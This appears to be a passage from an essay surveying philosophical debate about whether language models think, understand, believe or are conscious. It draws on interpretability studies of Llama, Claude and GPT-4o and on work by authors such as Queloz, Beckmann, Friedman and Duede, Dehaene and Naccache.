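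Both routes often contribute, and experiments can't easily separate them. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Removing one cause wouldn't change the outcome, even though both contributed. So when Arora and colleagues switched off a group of "Dallas Texas" neurons in Llama and "Austin" remained the top answer, the result didn't show that those neurons normally do nothing.

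We can reasonably say, then, that a model meets the criterion on particular tasks and to some degree, depending on how much of the support for an answer passes through interacting states. Meeting it on a single task is enough to distinguish a model from Blockhead, which never meets it, but is little evidence of how the model usually works. People also recite some answers from memory, such as 7 × 8 = 56, and we don't conclude from this that they can't think.

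Some mechanisms cover a much wider range of tasks than others. Haiku's method for capitals seemed to fit US states better than countries. By contrast, Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that handle additions of numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and later layers convert this into February.

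Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic who grants that models aren't Blockheads but thinks they succeed mainly on cases similar to their training examples. This sceptic could be right even if models have interacting internal states, because the claim is about which cases a model can handle rather than how it handles them.

### Understanding and belief

Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". Circuitry is sound if its states and transitions match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. The case must also activate this circuitry correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. Internal states could interact and still fail any of these conditions, for example by combining according to a false theory.

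Queloz and Beckmann's account also allows a model to understand something in one capacity but not another. They cite a test by Mancoridis and colleagues in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then ended the third line of such a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann prefer to say that the model has some of the relevant mechanisms but doesn't use them when it writes.

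Some kinds of understanding, though, may not require internal states to interact. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, which concern concepts, facts and general principles. To illustrate the lowest level, understanding concepts, they describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed this feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model claimed to be the bridge. The feature connects many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model says, but this doesn't show that it interacts with other internal states.

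Belief is harder to establish. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. The Dallas case also falls short of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's example, which concerns beliefs, because a "Texas" feature is closer to a concept than to the belief that Dallas is in Texas.

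Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence will never settle such questions unless researchers also study behaviour in many settings. They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list the defining features of belief, find an internal state that has them and conclude that the model has beliefs. But other states may fit the same list. A person can accept a claim, treating it as settled for practical purposes, without believing it. An engineer might accept that a bridge is weak because the consequences of being wrong are so serious. Acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief responds to evidence, so researchers have to vary both and observe the model's behaviour to tell them apart. A probe trained to label statements as true or false isn't designed to do this.

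Their argument is persuasive about belief but weaker against the claim that internal states interact. That claim doesn't depend on whether the states are beliefs, and the swaps already measure behaviour. They are right, though, that a few prompts can't show how widely a mechanism operates. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", they had to try several tasks to find that Claude used the swapped representation to name an author but not to continue the passage.

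Behaviour isn't sufficient either. Yetman imagines a woman who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road or taken every second right turn.

A model of Manhattan taxi routes shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that the model almost always predicted legal turns but did much worse when they forced it to take detours, and concluded that it had not recovered the true street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later found an accurate map in the model's activations. On unfamiliar routes, the model marked the taxi's position on the map too weakly, so noise could make it act as if the taxi were somewhere else. The detours had revealed the failure but could not show which part of the model caused it.

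### Consciousness

Dehaene and Naccache go further than the other philosophers and scientists discussed here. They say that, on a functionalist view, Claude has many of the ingredients that point to some degree of consciousness. They also list important differences. Claude has no body, and its weights don't change during a conversation, so it forms no lasting memory of events. It is also not yet clear whether information enters its workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way that marks conscious perception in people.

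All of this depends on their theory that being conscious of something is having it globally available for reasoning and report. They expect that once scientists can explain how such information is processed, no further question will remain about what it is like to be Claude. Someone who rejects the theory could accept every result about France, spiders and Texas and still deny that Claude is conscious of any of these things.
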